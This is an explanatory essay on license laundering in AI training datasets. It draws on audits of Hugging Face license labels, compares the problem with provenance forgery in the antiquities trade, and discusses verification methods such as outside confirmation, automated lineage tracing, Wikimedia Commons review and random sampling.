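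*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) covers a step that the Queen's studies mostly leave out, in which one developer finetunes another's model and uploads the result. The license changed in 15 percent of 320,065 such pairs of parent and child models, mostly to a more permissive one. The Gemma license, for example, changed most often to Apache-2.0 or MIT, and the non-commercial Creative Commons license often changed to MIT. But some permissive licenses changed to share-alike licenses or the GPL, which restrict reuse more.

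Model cards also get shorter from one generation to the next, with the child's card averaging about half the length of the parent's. About 30 percent of the children's cards contained a phrase like "automatically generated", and finetuning software probably wrote those cards. The software can record which model the user started from, but it can't record what the finetuning data was or who owned it unless the user enters that information.

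### Labels without the license text

The name of a license can also remain after the rest of the license has been lost. For their audit of "permissive washing", published in February 2026, Jewitt and colleagues examined the 28,724 chains in which the dataset, the model and the application each had one of three permissive labels (MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause). They downloaded the files where a license text would normally be and ran them through ScanCode, a program that recognizes license texts. They counted a text as present if at least 90 percent of it was there.

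| | Number checked | Had the full license text | Had a copyright notice | Had both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Well-known publishers were no better than the rest at including license texts. Of the 15 most-followed verified organizations on Hugging Face with items in the sample, 12 had not included a license text with any of those items. Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, published to help train models to be helpful and harmless, is labeled MIT but does not include the text of the MIT license.

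The most likely reason for the gap between datasets and applications is how the websites that host them present licenses. Programmers on GitHub expect to find a LICENSE file at the top of a project. Hugging Face displays a license tag instead, and the page looks complete without the license text, so few people notice that the text is missing.

Missing license texts matter more because people mostly don't credit the original makers either. The researchers took the few datasets and models that had both the license text and a copyright notice, and searched for the same notice downstream. It appeared in 16 of the 58 models trained on such datasets, and in 121 of the 2,104 applications that used such models (5.75 percent). The first figure rests on very few cases. The second is firmer, but it would miss applications that credit a model in different words, because the researchers searched for the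 exact notice.

The audit excluded Creative Commons licenses, which are common for text and images. Reusers can satisfy those by linking to the license, so a tag that links to the license text may be enough. The finding that 96.5 percent of datasets lacked the license text should therefore not be generalized to all datasets.

### Two kinds of laundering

The most complete audit so far is the July 2026 study *Don't Trust the Label*, in which Jewitt and colleagues traced licenses through 232,270 chains from dataset to model to application. The chains involved 3,120 datasets, 5,556 models and 24,076 applications. The study grouped licenses by what they require, with groups such as permissive, share-alike, copyleft and AI-model-specific, so a change from share-alike to MIT counts but a change from MIT to Apache-2.0 doesn't.

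*Unknown laundering* happens when a dataset or model with no declared license is used to build something that has one, as with Facebook's Apache-2.0 model trained on ImageNet-1K. About 62 percent of the chains from dataset to model to application contained at least one item with no declared license. When the dataset had no declared license, the model still had a definite one 88.8 percent of the time. When the model had none, the application had one 80.3 percent of the time.

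In about a quarter of the chains where the model had a license, the application had none. For example, the GitHub project ai-gradio uses SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a model whose license prohibits commercial use, but declares no license of its own. A careful company would notice the missing license and ask about it.

The researchers use the term *category laundering* for the replacement of one kind of license with another. They measured it on the 87,639 chains in which the dataset, model and application all had a license. In 37.5 percent of these, at least one license condition disappeared. Most of the losses happened between the dataset and the model, so a company that compares only the application's license with the model's will miss most of them.

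Permissive licenses survived from dataset to application 95.1 percent of the time. Every kind of license with stronger conditions survived less than 7 percent of the time. Of the 15,678 dataset-to-application chains that began with a share-alike dataset, 739 (4.7 percent) still had the share-alike license at the application. The image dataset wukong100m forbids commercial use and modified versions, but none of the 89 models trained on it has a license that forbids either.

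In the 2025 audit, about 91 percent of the licenses on GitHub projects were permissive, regardless of the upstream model or dataset. A programmer who always chooses MIT without checking the data would match every permissive dataset but no share-alike dataset. The 95.1 percent survival rate for permissive licenses is only slightly higher than the roughly 91 percent expected if nobody checked, so it is not necessarily the result of developers' care.

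This also means that an application's license is almost no evidence of its data's license. Suppose 95 percent of the applications built on permissive datasets have a permissive license, and so do 90 percent of those built on share-alike datasets. The likelihood ratio of a permissive license is then 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. The 90 percent is an assumption, but it can't be far off, since when a license's conditions are lost, the new license is nearly always permissive.

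Developers seem to respect the licenses they already know. They kept copyleft licenses like the GPL, which programmers have used for decades, 0.9 percent of the time when training a model on a dataset and 39 percent of the time when building an application on a model. For AI-specific licenses, the rates were 55.8 percent from dataset to model and 4.2 percent from model to application. The code-writing model StarCoder has a license that prohibits certain uses, but 314 of the 321 licensed applications built on the model don't mention that kind of license.

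The estimate for AI-specific licenses also depends heavily on the sample. The 2025 audit by the same team found that 0.4 percent survived the step from model to application, about a tenth of the share found in the other audit. Both audits suggest that these terms rarely reach the user, but neither number is precise.

Some of the losses may be legal. Lawyers disagree about whether a trained model is an adaptation of its data that triggers a share-alike clause. If it isn't, a company may train on Stack Exchange answers and license the model as it likes. The researchers also applied a stricter test than the law does to the 4,849 chains that start from Wikipedia. They report that only 86 preserved both of Wikipedia's licenses, one share-alike and one copyleft. But for most of its text, Wikipedia lets reusers choose either license, so keeping one would be enough.

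### A few datasets cause most of the problem

Ten percent of the datasets with no license account for 89.5 percent of the cases in which a model trained on such a dataset gained a license. ImageNet-1K led to 243 models, 208 of which have a license, and through them to 1,709 applications. BookCorpus, a collection of self-published novels, led to 1,695 applications.

This makes the problem much more manageable than it looks from the totals. Hugging Face could deal with most of these cases by establishing the correct terms for a few dozen famous datasets and displaying them on every model that lists one as training data, without investigating thousands of obscure uploads.

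A dataset counted as having no declared license can still come with conditions. ImageNet's managers ask researchers who download it to agree to use it only for non-commercial research and education. Because this is not a standard license, and the audit grouped vague labels like "other" with blanks, ImageNet-1K appears in the figures as having no declared license. Apache-2.0 models trained on it don't mention its conditions. Other datasets in the group may have unusual terms too. If so, the share with no terms at all is smaller than the audit suggests, and more of the unknown laundering consists of ignoring real restrictions.

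### What the samples leave out

The Queen's audits from dataset to application can follow only models whose uploaders listed their training data in Hugging Face's metadata. In August 2025, uploaders had done so for 136,890 of 1,922,385 models, or 7.1 percent. The audit of license texts also cites an earlier study by another research team, which put the share at about 14 percent. Uploaders name the model they started from more often, in 29.6 percent of cases.

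It's hard to guess whether the missing models handle licenses better or worse. People who list their data may be more careful about licenses, in which case the true losses are larger. But a hobbyist who copies a list of datasets into a model card may be less careful than a company whose lawyers checked everything and advised against publishing the list.

The audits also concentrate on popular items. They cover models that people have liked, applications in public GitHub projects, and almost only programs written in Python. The July study dropped about 12 percent of its chains because the researchers could not classify a license. None of the audits cover commercial products that run on private servers, which are the most likely to interest a rights holder who wants damages.

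None of these methods would detect a carefully forged record. If someone uploads pirated novels with a card that describes them as public-domain books, the audit records a public-domain dataset. If a developer trains a model on that dataset and chooses a matching license, the chain counts as one in which the license survived. A developer can also hide a model's data without lying by leaving the training-data field blank, which excludes the model from the sample along with nine out of ten others.

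## Error or fraud, and how far the comparison with antiquities holds

The audits show that many dataset labels are wrong, and the antiquities cases show that some dealers forge papers when buyers insist on them. Even together, these findings don't show that people are forging dataset documentation.

The antiquities cases rest on evidence of what the dealers knew. Nancy Wiener admitted her false statements in court, and prosecutors could quote Douglas Latchford telling a collector what to put on an invoice. Boxer's *Beyond "Due Diligence"* describes the archives of two other dealers, Giacomo Medici and Gianfranco Becchina, which contained photographs of looted antiquities with soil still on them. A dealer who kept such a photograph would have known that the object did not come from an old family collection.

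An audit of labels does not provide evidence of this kind. Jewitt and colleagues state that their study of missing license texts sorts datasets by label and does not infer what the uploader intended. They measured only whether certain files were present, although their term "permissive washing" sounds like an accusation.

The evidence supports the narrower conclusion that someone could easily sell pirated data under a false record and few buyers would notice. How many people do this is unknown.

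### Telling a mistake from a fraud

Widespread error can hide fraud. Suppose uploaders to a platform have deliberately falsified the labels of 100 datasets, and another 2,000 labels contain honest mistakes. An investigator who finds a wrong label then has a 1 in 21 chance of having found a fraud, and will probably give up after the first dozen turn out to be mistakes. If the platform cut the honest mistakes to 100, half of the wrong labels would be fraudulent. When mistakes are common, a dishonest uploader can also plausibly claim to have copied the license from GitHub like everyone else.

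Frequent errors let a forger pass off a false label as a mistake, but they also make careful buyers stop trusting labels. The Hugging Face labels of 2023 were such poor evidence of commercial rights that a company with a good legal department would have ignored them. The excuse of error is most useful against small developers who read the tag and download the files. It is much less useful in a sale to a large company that asks for a letter from the publisher, because a forged letter cannot plausibly be explained as a mistake.

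The 2023 audit found that wrong license labels on Hugging Face were mostly too permissive. Among datasets with a definite label, 122 of the 215 restricted ones were labeled as allowing commercial use, while only 3 of the 179 commercially usable ones had a label that was too strict. A cheat would falsify in that direction, but honest mistakes probably would lean that way too, because volunteers seem to have copied the license on the code, and most code licenses are permissive. The audit's annotators also chose the strictest license whenever they found several, which raised the count of labels that were too permissive.

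If every cheat picks a permissive license and nine in ten careless developers do too, cheats are only about 1.1 times (1 / 0.9) as likely as careless developers to use a permissive label. The drift toward permissive labels therefore barely helps distinguish fraud from error.

Jewitt and colleagues suggest that developers who cannot satisfy an upstream license put a permissive license on their own work or drop the license. They offer this as a likely explanation and did not test it. A developer who does this has read the restriction and chosen to ignore it, which is deliberate but not forgery. The same figures would result if developers put Apache-2.0 on everything without checking upstream licenses.

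How uploaders respond to being told that a label is wrong would be more informative. A volunteer who copied the wrong license will usually fix it. By contrast, after prosecutors seized Nedjemankh's coffin, the dealer's lawyer sent the museum more false evidence. A platform could write to the uploaders of a few hundred mislabeled datasets and record who corrects the label and who uploads the same files again under another name. A failure to reply would prove little, because people abandon their accounts.

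Auditors could also look at who benefits from wrong license labels. If the errors come from habit, they should be about as common on a hobbyist's free model as on a company's paid one, but if people choose the wrong labels for gain, they should cluster where the true license would have blocked a sale.

Any such study would still miss the careful forgers, so the errors that audits catch are probably more innocent than the ones they miss.

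### Where data differs from a stolen statue

Copied data resembles a vase from a secret dig in that nobody reports it missing. An author whose novel is copied still has it and may never find out, whereas priests notice when their temple's only bronze Ganesh is gone.

The original of a copied text still exists, so a publisher can compare its own file with the suspect one word for word. Nobody can do this with a vase from an unrecorded tomb unless the looters photographed it. Data is therefore much easier to check, but only for someone who has both files, and outsiders often have only their own. A match also proves only that someone copied the text, possibly with the publisher's permission.

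The antiquities trade handles far fewer items than the trade in AI training data. Devlin (2023), in *Antiquity market trends in Cycladic figurines, 2000–19*, counted 129 sales of the small Bronze Age marble figures at three auction houses in 20 years. LG's tracing system had to follow thousands of datasets back to thousands more sources, and a single dataset can contain millions of documents. The Met could have spent a month checking a coffin that cost €3.5 million, but nobody will contact the author of a web page worth a tiny fraction of a cent, so data buyers have to check suppliers, whole datasets or samples. A false record also does more damage in training data, because a false label on a popular dataset can reach thousands of applications, whereas a forged letter is used to sell one statue.

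The most important difference is legal. Devlin notes that in some European countries a buyer can acquire good title to a stolen object by purchasing it in good faith. That protection depends on the buyer's honesty, whereas copyright law also considers how the copier uses the work. In the United States, fair use can make training lawful even without the owner's consent.

How often it does so is unsettled. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that two June 2025 rulings on AI training, against Anthropic and Meta, depended on the facts of each case. The US Copyright Office had concluded the month before that some training may be fair use and some may not. On 29 September 2026 a US appeals court ruled on AI training for the first time. Brinsa's *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026) reports that the court found against Ross Intelligence, which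 had trained a legal research tool on 2,243 of Westlaw's summaries of points of law to compete with Westlaw. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court specified that this was not a generative AI case.

A false label therefore doesn't always hide an unlawful act. If the training was fair use, the developer didn't need the license named in the false "mit" tag. Europe's exceptions for text and data mining can also make a license unnecessary if the owners haven't opted out, but a license tag doesn't usually show whether they have.

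A company that expects to win on fair use has little reason to forge a license but good reason not to disclose its sources. This is one reason to expect more omissions than forgeries from AI developers. Forged licenses are more likely to come from people who sell data to developers.

Mahari and Longpre, in *Discit ergo est*, argue that fair use is less likely to protect unauthorized training on datasets created for training AI, such as sets of model questions and answers, than on other data. They reason that training is the intended purpose of these datasets, and that taking them for free undercuts a market in which their makers could sell them. They found that 23 percent of such datasets had research-only or non-commercial licenses, which suggests that some makers would accept payment for commercial use. A false permissive label on a dataset made for training is therefore more likely to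 conceal infringement than the same label on scraped web pages.

Courts may also care how a developer got its copy, as the judge did in Anthropic's case. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a group that represents rights holders, argues in a brief in the lawsuits against OpenAI that knowingly using pirated sources should weigh heavily against fair use. If courts adopt that view, a developer that relied on a false label could use it as evidence that it didn't know the source was pirated, which would give developers a reason not to check labels too closely.

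### Whether good provenance raises an antiquity's price

The comparison also assumes that a better record earns the seller more money, which scholars of the antiquities market dispute. Brodie coined the term "autoregulation" in *Provenance and price* (2014) for the idea that buyers avoid objects without a history from before 1970 because they worry about illicit trade and resale value. Dealers like this idea because it implies that the market needs no further regulation.

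*Market Responses to Court Rulings* (Beltrametti and Marrone, 2016) studied 20 years of auctions and found that after courts punished dealers, a larger share of antiquities had a documented history and buyers paid a higher premium for those that did.

The evidence is stronger for paintings. *In Art We Trust* (Li, Ma and Renneboog, 2021) analyzed 1.8 million auction records and found that prices were 21 percent higher when the catalog listed past owners and 54 percent higher when it cited books or articles about the work. Good paintings attract more scholarship, so some of this difference reflects quality. But when Christie's improved its provenance information in 2012 after a lawsuit, its prices rose by 37 percent relative to those at Sotheby's. Buyers of paintings mostly worry about fakes, though, and a genuine antiquity can still have been looted.

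*Through a glass, darkly*, a study of Sotheby's sales in New York, objects that such research mistakes business decisions for ethical ones. Sotheby's stopped selling ancient Iraqi cylinder seals almost completely after 2003, when the United Nations reaffirmed a ban on trade in Iraqi antiquities. But it also stopped selling seals that had left Iraq decades earlier, which suggests the ban was not the only reason. Seals are cheap (the median lot in one 1998 collection sold for $977), and a dealer reported in 2004 that Sotheby's would generally accept only lots worth at least $5,000. The company was moving upmarket in every department. This is a good reason to distrust studies that count sales, but it is less of a problem for studies that compare prices.

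Yates (2022), in *What auction catalogue analysis cannot tell us about the market*, examined a 2013 sale of 313 ancient American pieces at Sotheby's in Paris. At least six countries objected beforehand, and more than half the lots failed to sell. Of the lots with a recorded date before 1970, 56 percent sold, compared with 38 percent of the later ones. Yates doubts that this shows buyers policing themselves, partly because pieces that surfaced in the 1980s sold more often than those that surfaced in the 1960s.

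That detail is weak evidence, since one more sale from the 1960s group would have nearly erased the difference. A better reason for doubt is that lots from countries that had asked for returns sold more often than the rest (51 percent compared with 36 percent), though buyers who feared a claim would be expected to avoid them.

In the figurine sales Devlin studied, lots with an old or traceable history averaged more than three times the price of the others in New York, but in London they averaged less. A few sales can move such averages a lot. One figurine sold in New York for $16.9 million, nearly five times the total for the 31 New York lots with recent or untraceable histories. Christie's praised its "great provenance", which included Robin Symes, a dealer later exposed as central to a looting ring.

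Buyers probably do pay a premium for provenance, at least in New York, although nobody has measured it well. But a forger doesn't need a large average premium. *Missing in Action* (2026), a study of risky lots at Christie's, describes provenance as having changed from a "plus" into a requirement. A buyer who requires papers won't buy an object without them at any price, and the Met presumably would not have bought its coffin without an export license. These studies also mostly accept the catalogs' claims, so they measure what buyers pay for a stated history, whether or not it is true.

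### The premium for data

Most public datasets are free, so a false label can't raise their price. It can attract users and citations, which the uploader may value, but this is a much weaker motive than the millions a museum might pay for an antiquity.

Paid data is different because the buyer is paying mostly for permission. The same novel may be available for free from a pirate library and for a fee from its publisher, and a model would learn the same things from either file, though the publisher's copy may be more convenient and have cleaner text. Someone who buys a looted vase with forged papers still gets a vase, but a seller who downloads pirated books and forges the publisher's consent is selling almost nothing except the forged record. Provenance could therefore account for a much larger share of the price of data than of antiquities.

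The reward for faking a license will depend on the courts. If Beltrametti and Marrone are right that punishment raises the premium for good papers, Anthropic's settlement and the ruling against Ross should raise what developers will pay for licensed data, which would increase that reward. A broad ruling that training is fair use would reduce both, though developers would still want proof that their copies weren't pirated. The Copyright Alliance argues that a robust market in training licenses already exists, but it has an interest in saying so because lost licensing income counts against fair use.

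### Which lessons carry over

The clearest lesson from the antiquities trade is that sellers produce whatever documents buyers demand, and it applies best to data that is sold. If a company starts asking its suppliers for signed consent, some of the signatures will probably be false, even if every wrong label on Hugging Face today is an honest mistake.

Checking provenance with someone other than the seller also works for data, and it should be easier than with antiquities. Collectors who bought a vase in the 1960s are often dead, and families do lose receipts. Most training datasets are only a few years old, and their makers can usually be contacted. A data seller who can name only a defunct startup as the source therefore has a weaker excuse than an antiquities seller with missing receipts.

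## Checking the documents: outside confirmation, lineage tracing and sampling

In February 2008 the National Gallery of Australia paid $5 million for a bronze of the god Shiva dancing in a ring of flames. The seller was Subhash Kapoor, the Manhattan dealer whose girlfriend had vouched for the Toledo museum's Ganesh. Thieves had taken the Shiva from a village temple in Tamil Nadu two years earlier, and the gallery's year of checks did not stop the purchase.

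### The checks on the dancing Shiva

Kapoor claimed that Abdulla Mehgoub, a Sudanese diplomat, bought the bronze from a Delhi dealer in May 1970, six months before the UNESCO convention, and that Mehgoub's widow sold it to Kapoor in 2004. He supplied receipts for both sales and a letter from her. The National Gallery of Australia's *Shiva as Lord of the Dance* (2014), published after the scandal broke, lists everything the gallery had done.

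| What the gallery did | Who controlled the evidence | Why it didn't expose the theft |
|---|---|---|
| Read the receipts and the letter | Kapoor | His gallery had forged the history |
| Confirmed that the Mehgoubs existed and lived at the stated addresses | Kapoor, who chose the names | Real people, false story |
| Asked about the couple's circumstances | Kapoor | He wrote the answer |
| Obtained a written warranty | Kapoor | A promise gave no information about the bronze |
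| Searched Interpol's database, a Tamil Nadu police website and the Art Loss Register | Police and a private company | Nobody had reported the theft yet |
| Looked through published bronzes and archive photographs | Scholars and archives | The gallery did not find the picture that mattered |
| Consulted an expert in India | The expert | He reportedly raised no concerns |
| Hired a lawyer to review its procedures | The lawyer | He urged a much deeper inquiry, and the gallery bought anyway |

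*Case Dancing Shiva Statue* (Frith, Velioglu Yildizci and Renold, 2015) reports that Kapoor's manager, Aaron Freedman, pleaded guilty in 2013 and admitted forging the bronze's history. The forged history was apparently the second version. Chasing Aphrodite's *Reckless* reproduces an earlier one that named a collector in Washington, and suggests that Kapoor dropped it because it was unlikely to survive scrutiny.

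The gallery had one outside fact that should have worried it. The widow's supposed address was a small duplex near Philadelphia that sold for $83,000 in 2005, though Kapoor attributed art worth more than $30 million to her collection. When the gallery asked him to explain the couple's moves, Kapoor replied that the husband had retired, become depressed and spent their money, and that she had kept the art so he couldn't spend that too.

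The gallery did not contact her, citing privacy concerns. In a later lawsuit, it claimed that Kapoor's business had forged her letter, Courthouse News reports in *Gallery Claims Ancient Shiva Statue Was Hot*. If so, calling her might have stopped the sale.

Australian journalists identified the expert as Ramachandran Nagaswamy, a leading authority on Chola dynasty bronzes such as the Shiva. He told them he had "absolutely no recollection" of speaking to anyone at the gallery.

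Villagers did not report the theft until August 2008, six months after the purchase, so the police lists could not have helped. A photograph that the French Institute of Pondicherry took of the Shiva in its temple in 1994 could have revealed the theft. Indian investigators later matched it to the gallery's bronze on seven features. The gallery had looked at archive photographs, so this one may not have been easy to find in 2008.

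Six weeks before the purchase, the lawyer, Shane Simpson, had written to the gallery, calling the documentation "at best, thin" and listing theft from a temple among the likely explanations. He suggested asking India's Central Bureau of Investigation and Indian diplomats whether they objected, consulting leading Chola specialists, and getting export papers from the widow. *Australia's ill-advised purchase of Indian artefact* (Gilbert, 2014) quotes the gallery's chairman conceding that it had not acted on all of this advice.

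Even Simpson relied on Kapoor's dates. The bronze left India in November 2006, but he told the gallery that it had probably left before the UNESCO convention or India's 1972 law existed, and that there was therefore "a high degree of certainty" that no claim under either could succeed.

After Australia returned the Shiva to India in 2014, the gallery reviewed its Asian collection and asked Susan Crennan, a former High Court judge, to assess the results independently. She required each object to have a credible chain of ownership and to have left its country of origin before 1970 or legally afterwards. According to Chasing Aphrodite's *The Crennan Report* (2016), 22 of the first 36 objects failed, 14 of them from Kapoor. That rate is a poor guide to the gallery's other 5,000 or so Asian objects, because the review began with many of the most suspicious ones.

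Crennan advised buyers to contact living former owners directly and to accept no dealer's word without independent support, however reputable the dealer. She also recommended listing doubtful objects on a public website so that a true owner could come forward. The gallery had shown the Shiva on its website since early 2008, so outsiders could compare it with pictures from India, but they did not publish the match until 2013.

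### What makes a check count

Half of the gallery's checks used evidence that Kapoor supplied or arranged. His receipts would have looked the same whether or not the bronze was stolen, so their likelihood ratio was close to 1. A check is useful only if the seller doesn't control the evidence it relies on.

The outside record must be beyond the seller's control, and it must also be one in which the problem would have appeared by the time the buyer looks. The police website was entirely outside Kapoor's control, but searching it could not have exposed the theft before August 2008.

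Contacting a former owner passes this test only if the buyer finds the owner independently. Toledo's curator spoke to the woman Kapoor had named as the former owner, but she was Kapoor's accomplice. Crennan's advice works better when the buyer asks the former owner for something an accomplice would struggle to produce, such as an export record that officials can confirm from their own files.

Suppose a company offers an AI developer 50,000 novels with a publisher's signed consent letter. Calling the number on the letter proves very little, because a forger would put a friend's number there. The developer could instead find the publisher's rights department on the publisher's own website and ask whether it signed. This might take half an hour, and the forger can't easily control the answer. The developer could also search for lawsuits and takedown notices, but a clean result would prove little,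 as with the gallery's police search.

Dates also need outside confirmation, because an uploader can set any date in a Git history. The Internet Archive, a nonprofit that stores dated snapshots of websites, may have a copy of the dataset's page with a date that the uploader did not choose.

A determined forger can still corrupt outside records, as John Drewe did in the Tate's archive, but most people who mislabel a dataset would not go to that trouble.

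### Tracing a dataset's sources by machine

Asking the publisher works when there is only one, but a large dataset can have hundreds of sources, which have sources of their own, and the buyer has to identify them before contacting them. LG's NEXUS system, which found many risky sources behind permissive labels, identifies them automatically.

A user gives the tool the address of a dataset's web page. Its AI agent collects sources and license terms from that page and related ones, such as the research paper and the code repository, and follows each source upstream until it finds nothing more. It stores its results, so it examines a common source like Wikipedia only once.

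The system then gives the dataset the worst score found anywhere in its lineage on each question. As a formula, the overall score is

$$R_{\text{agg}} = \sum_c w_c \min_d R_c(d)$$

where $c$ runs over the questions, $w_c$ is the weight of a question, $d$ runs over the dataset and everything upstream of it, and $R_c(d)$ is the score of item $d$ on question $c$, from 1 (riskiest) to 5. Because the formula finds the minimum separately for each question, a dataset can score worse than any of its sources. If one source allows changes but contains personal data, and another has no personal data but forbids changes, a dataset built from both does badly on both questions.

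To test the agent, Kim and colleagues drew 216 datasets from the 1,000 most downloaded on Hugging Face. Five legal experts searched for each dataset's sources and license terms, then pooled their answers into a key. The score for a list is the number of items it shares with the key, divided by the number that appear in either one. If the key has ten sources and the agent lists nine of them and one wrong one, it scores 9/11, or 82 percent.

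| | Sources | License terms | Time per dataset | Cost per dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEXUS agent | 81% | 96% | 53 seconds | $0.29 |
| Lawyers | 64% | 88% | 40 minutes | $207 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 25% | 40% | not reported | not reported |
| Perplexity Pro | 28% | 22% | not reported | not reported |

At these rates, examining all 17,429 items in LG's larger study would cost about $5,000 by machine and $3.6 million with lawyers. LG designed the test and trained the agent for this task, so the accuracy comparison probably overstates the agent's advantage. The two general chatbots date from September 2024, and current versions would very likely do far better. But lawyers cost about 700 times as much as the agent, and no reasonable correction would close that gap.

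Mistakes early in a trace matter more than later ones, because an agent that misses a source also misses everything upstream of it. If an agent finds 81 percent of the sources at each step, and the misses are independent, it reaches a source three steps up about 53 percent of the time (0.81³). A lawyer who finds 64 percent at each step reaches it about 26 percent of the time. Real results should be somewhat better, since a popular source like Common Crawl can often be reached by several routes.

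The more serious problem is that the experts who wrote the answer key were also working from public web pages. An agent that matched them perfectly would report what those pages state, and an uploader may have written them, so the agent would accept a forged card just as the audits would. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their system gives equal weight to all the license information it collects, whatever its reliability. A better version would give more weight to a license on the original publisher's site than to one on a stranger's copy, as the Data Provenance Initiative's annotators did by hand.

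The scoring also favors uploaders who leave out their sources. The agent found no upstream sources for 1,526 of the 3,612 datasets it started from (42 percent), and it scored these using only the datasets' own terms. Some really have no upstream sources, such as questions that a company's employees wrote from scratch. Others come with no explanation of how they were made. An uploader who honestly lists 20 sources will therefore usually get a worse score than one who lists none. A buyer can correct for this by counting an unexplained blank against a dataset until its maker confirms that there is nothing to list.

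Tracing is good at catching honest mistakes and laundering in which each intermediary tells the truth. An agent could trace Adobe's SlimLM back to Bibliotik in a few minutes, because everyone along the chain named their source. If someone lies at the start of the chain, tracing does little more than identify that person, so that the buyer knows whose claim to test.

### How the Common Pile chose its sources

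Kandpal and colleagues mostly avoided this problem when they built the Common Pile, an eight-terabyte collection of openly licensed text. They included a source only if they were confident that the copyright holder had supplied the license information. They therefore excluded some popular collections, including YouTube Commons, a Hacker News dataset on the data-sharing site Kaggle, and OpenAlex, a large index of research papers whose license data is known to be inaccurate.

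The safest sources were those whose legal status depends on a fact no uploader controls. Work that US federal employees write as part of their jobs has no copyright in the United States, so the team could use documents from the Government Publishing Office without relying on an uploader's label. Books published in the US before 1929 are in the public domain there, and a library catalog lists the publication year.

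Where the team had to rely on a license, it looked for a second piece of evidence or checked the source instead of each item. For open-access books, it required an approved license statement in the book itself as well as in the online directory. YouTube uploaders often apply an open license to other people's videos, so the team hand-picked more than 2,000 channels that consistently publish their own material. Those channels supplied 1.1 million videos, or about 550 for each channel reviewed.

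The team also downloaded about 330,000 wikis whose metadata listed an open license, then removed those that seemed to contain a lot of laundered text, such as collections of song lyrics. This check tests whether the labeler could plausibly own that kind of content, regardless of the label. Fans who run a lyrics site almost never hold the rights to the songs.

Software had found Creative Commons notices on ordinary web pages, but only 537 of the 1,000 largest sites with such a notice turned out to license all their text. Kandpal and colleagues give several reasons why software identifies licenses poorly. Many sites show their license as an image, which a text search misses. Some people write phrases like "MIT-ish terms", or put "All rights reserved" next to an open license. Kandpal and colleagues found no reliable automatic method and often went back to human review.

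Being this careful excludes a lot of data. The team trained two models on the collection, and they did about as well as models of the same size trained on the same amount of unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 2 from 2023. But for the larger run, of two trillion tokens, the team had to repeat some sources up to 16 times. Qwen3 8B, a model of similar size trained on 36 trillion tokens, scored higher on most tests. A company building a frontier model could not get enough text this way today.

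The collection is not completely clean, as its makers point out. A government report can quote a copyrighted book, and for source code they relied on another project's license-detection software. But the vetting ensures that most of the remaining errors are small ones inside honest sources, which is much better than having a dataset where nobody knows who chose the labels.

### Reviewers and bad-uploader lists at Wikimedia Commons

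Wikimedia Commons, the library of free pictures that Wikipedia draws on, has dealt with license laundering for years and has a working system for it. Someone who wants a copyrighted photo on Commons can post it on the photo site Flickr, mark it as free, and copy it to Commons, with the Flickr page as evidence for the license. Volunteers call this "Flickr washing", according to Wikimedia Commons' *Flickr files*.

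Anyone who copies a picture from Flickr to Commons has to mark it for review. A bot usually checks it within a minute or two by comparing the license on Flickr with the one on Commons. Flickr users can change a license at any time, so the bot's dated note also helps later if the owner switches to a stricter license and disputes the copy.

A laundered photo passes that comparison with Flickr because the launderer set the license there too. Human reviewers have to answer a harder question, given in Wikimedia Commons' *License review* as "Are they really the copyright holder?" The community approves each reviewer after a public discussion, and since 2012 reviewers have not been allowed to approve their own uploads.

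Wikimedia Commons' *License laundering* lists ways to answer the question, and nearly all of them use evidence that the uploader didn't prepare for the purpose:

- Search for the image elsewhere on the web, to see whether an official source has it.
- Look at the user's other photos. If they come from many cameras and differ wildly in style and quality, the user is probably collecting other people's work.
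- If the account claims to belong to an organization, check whether the organization's own website links to it.
- Ask the user politely where the picture came from. People who borrowed a picture are often happy to admit it.

The last suggestion would be useless against Kapoor. It works on Flickr because most of these uploaders are careless rather than criminal, and the same is probably true of most people who mislabel datasets.

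Commons also keeps lists of Flickr users known to post pictures with doubtful licenses, and the bot flags anything from them. According to Wikimedia Commons' *Flickr review templates*, reviewers should check each flagged picture carefully, because some users are listed for only some of their pictures. Such a list takes little work, but a listed user can get around it by opening a new account.

The weak point is a shortage of reviewers. A snapshot of the review page, apparently from October 2024, lists 75,670 files in the general queue and nearly 1.6 million unverified scans from the Internet Archive. In an undated comment on Wikimedia Phabricator, the project's bug tracker, a developer counted 256 license reviewers and 225 administrators. If those numbers were accurate for 2024, the general queue alone contained more than 150 files for each volunteer.

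Hugging Face could copy most of this. A script could compare each re-uploaded dataset's license with the one on the original page, and a reviewer could check an uploader's other datasets for the same kind of hodgepodge. The site could also check whether the university or publisher named on a card links to the account from its own website. Reviewers who started with the most popular datasets would soon reach the few that account for most of the known license losses. Obscure datasets would stay unreviewed, though, and a forger who knew this would keep a dataset obscure and sell it privately.

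### How many records to sample

A buyer who can't check everything can check a random sample. Let $p$ be the share of records that are bad, $s$ the chance that the check recognizes a bad record when it meets one, and $n$ the number of records checked. Each random draw exposes a bad record with probability $ps$, so the chance that all $n$ draws miss is $(1-ps)^n$, and

$$P(\text{at least one found}) = 1 - (1 - ps)^n$$

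This table assumes that the check recognizes 80 percent of the bad records it meets.

| Share of records that are bad | Chance that 300 checks find one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | nearly 100% | 36 |
| 1% | 91% | 373 |
| 0.1% | 21% | 3,744 |
| 0.01% | 2.4% | about 37,400 |

Checking 300 records is about as informative for a dataset of a billion records as for one of a million, so sampling is very efficient when a large share of the records is bad. A dataset that is 1 percent bad passes 300 checks only 9 percent of the time, and a clean one always passes if there are no false alarms, so passing gives a likelihood ratio of about 11 in favor of the dataset being clean. If only 0.1 percent of the records are bad, the ratio is about 1.3.

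The hardest number to know is $s$. For licensing questions it is close to zero unless the reviewer consults outside evidence, which takes time. If each check took as long and cost as much as a trace by LG's lawyers, 300 checks would take 200 hours and cost $62,000.

The buyer's response to a bad record also matters. Under China's 2024 guidance, a dataset passes if at least 96 percent of a 4,000-item sample is acceptable, so up to 160 items can fail. If 1 percent of a dataset's items infringed copyright, the sample would contain about 40 of them, and the dataset would pass even if reviewers caught every one. That threshold may suit screening for offensive content, where a few bad items do limited harm. For provenance, a single pirated novel in the sample is a reason to trace where it came from and remove everything from that source.

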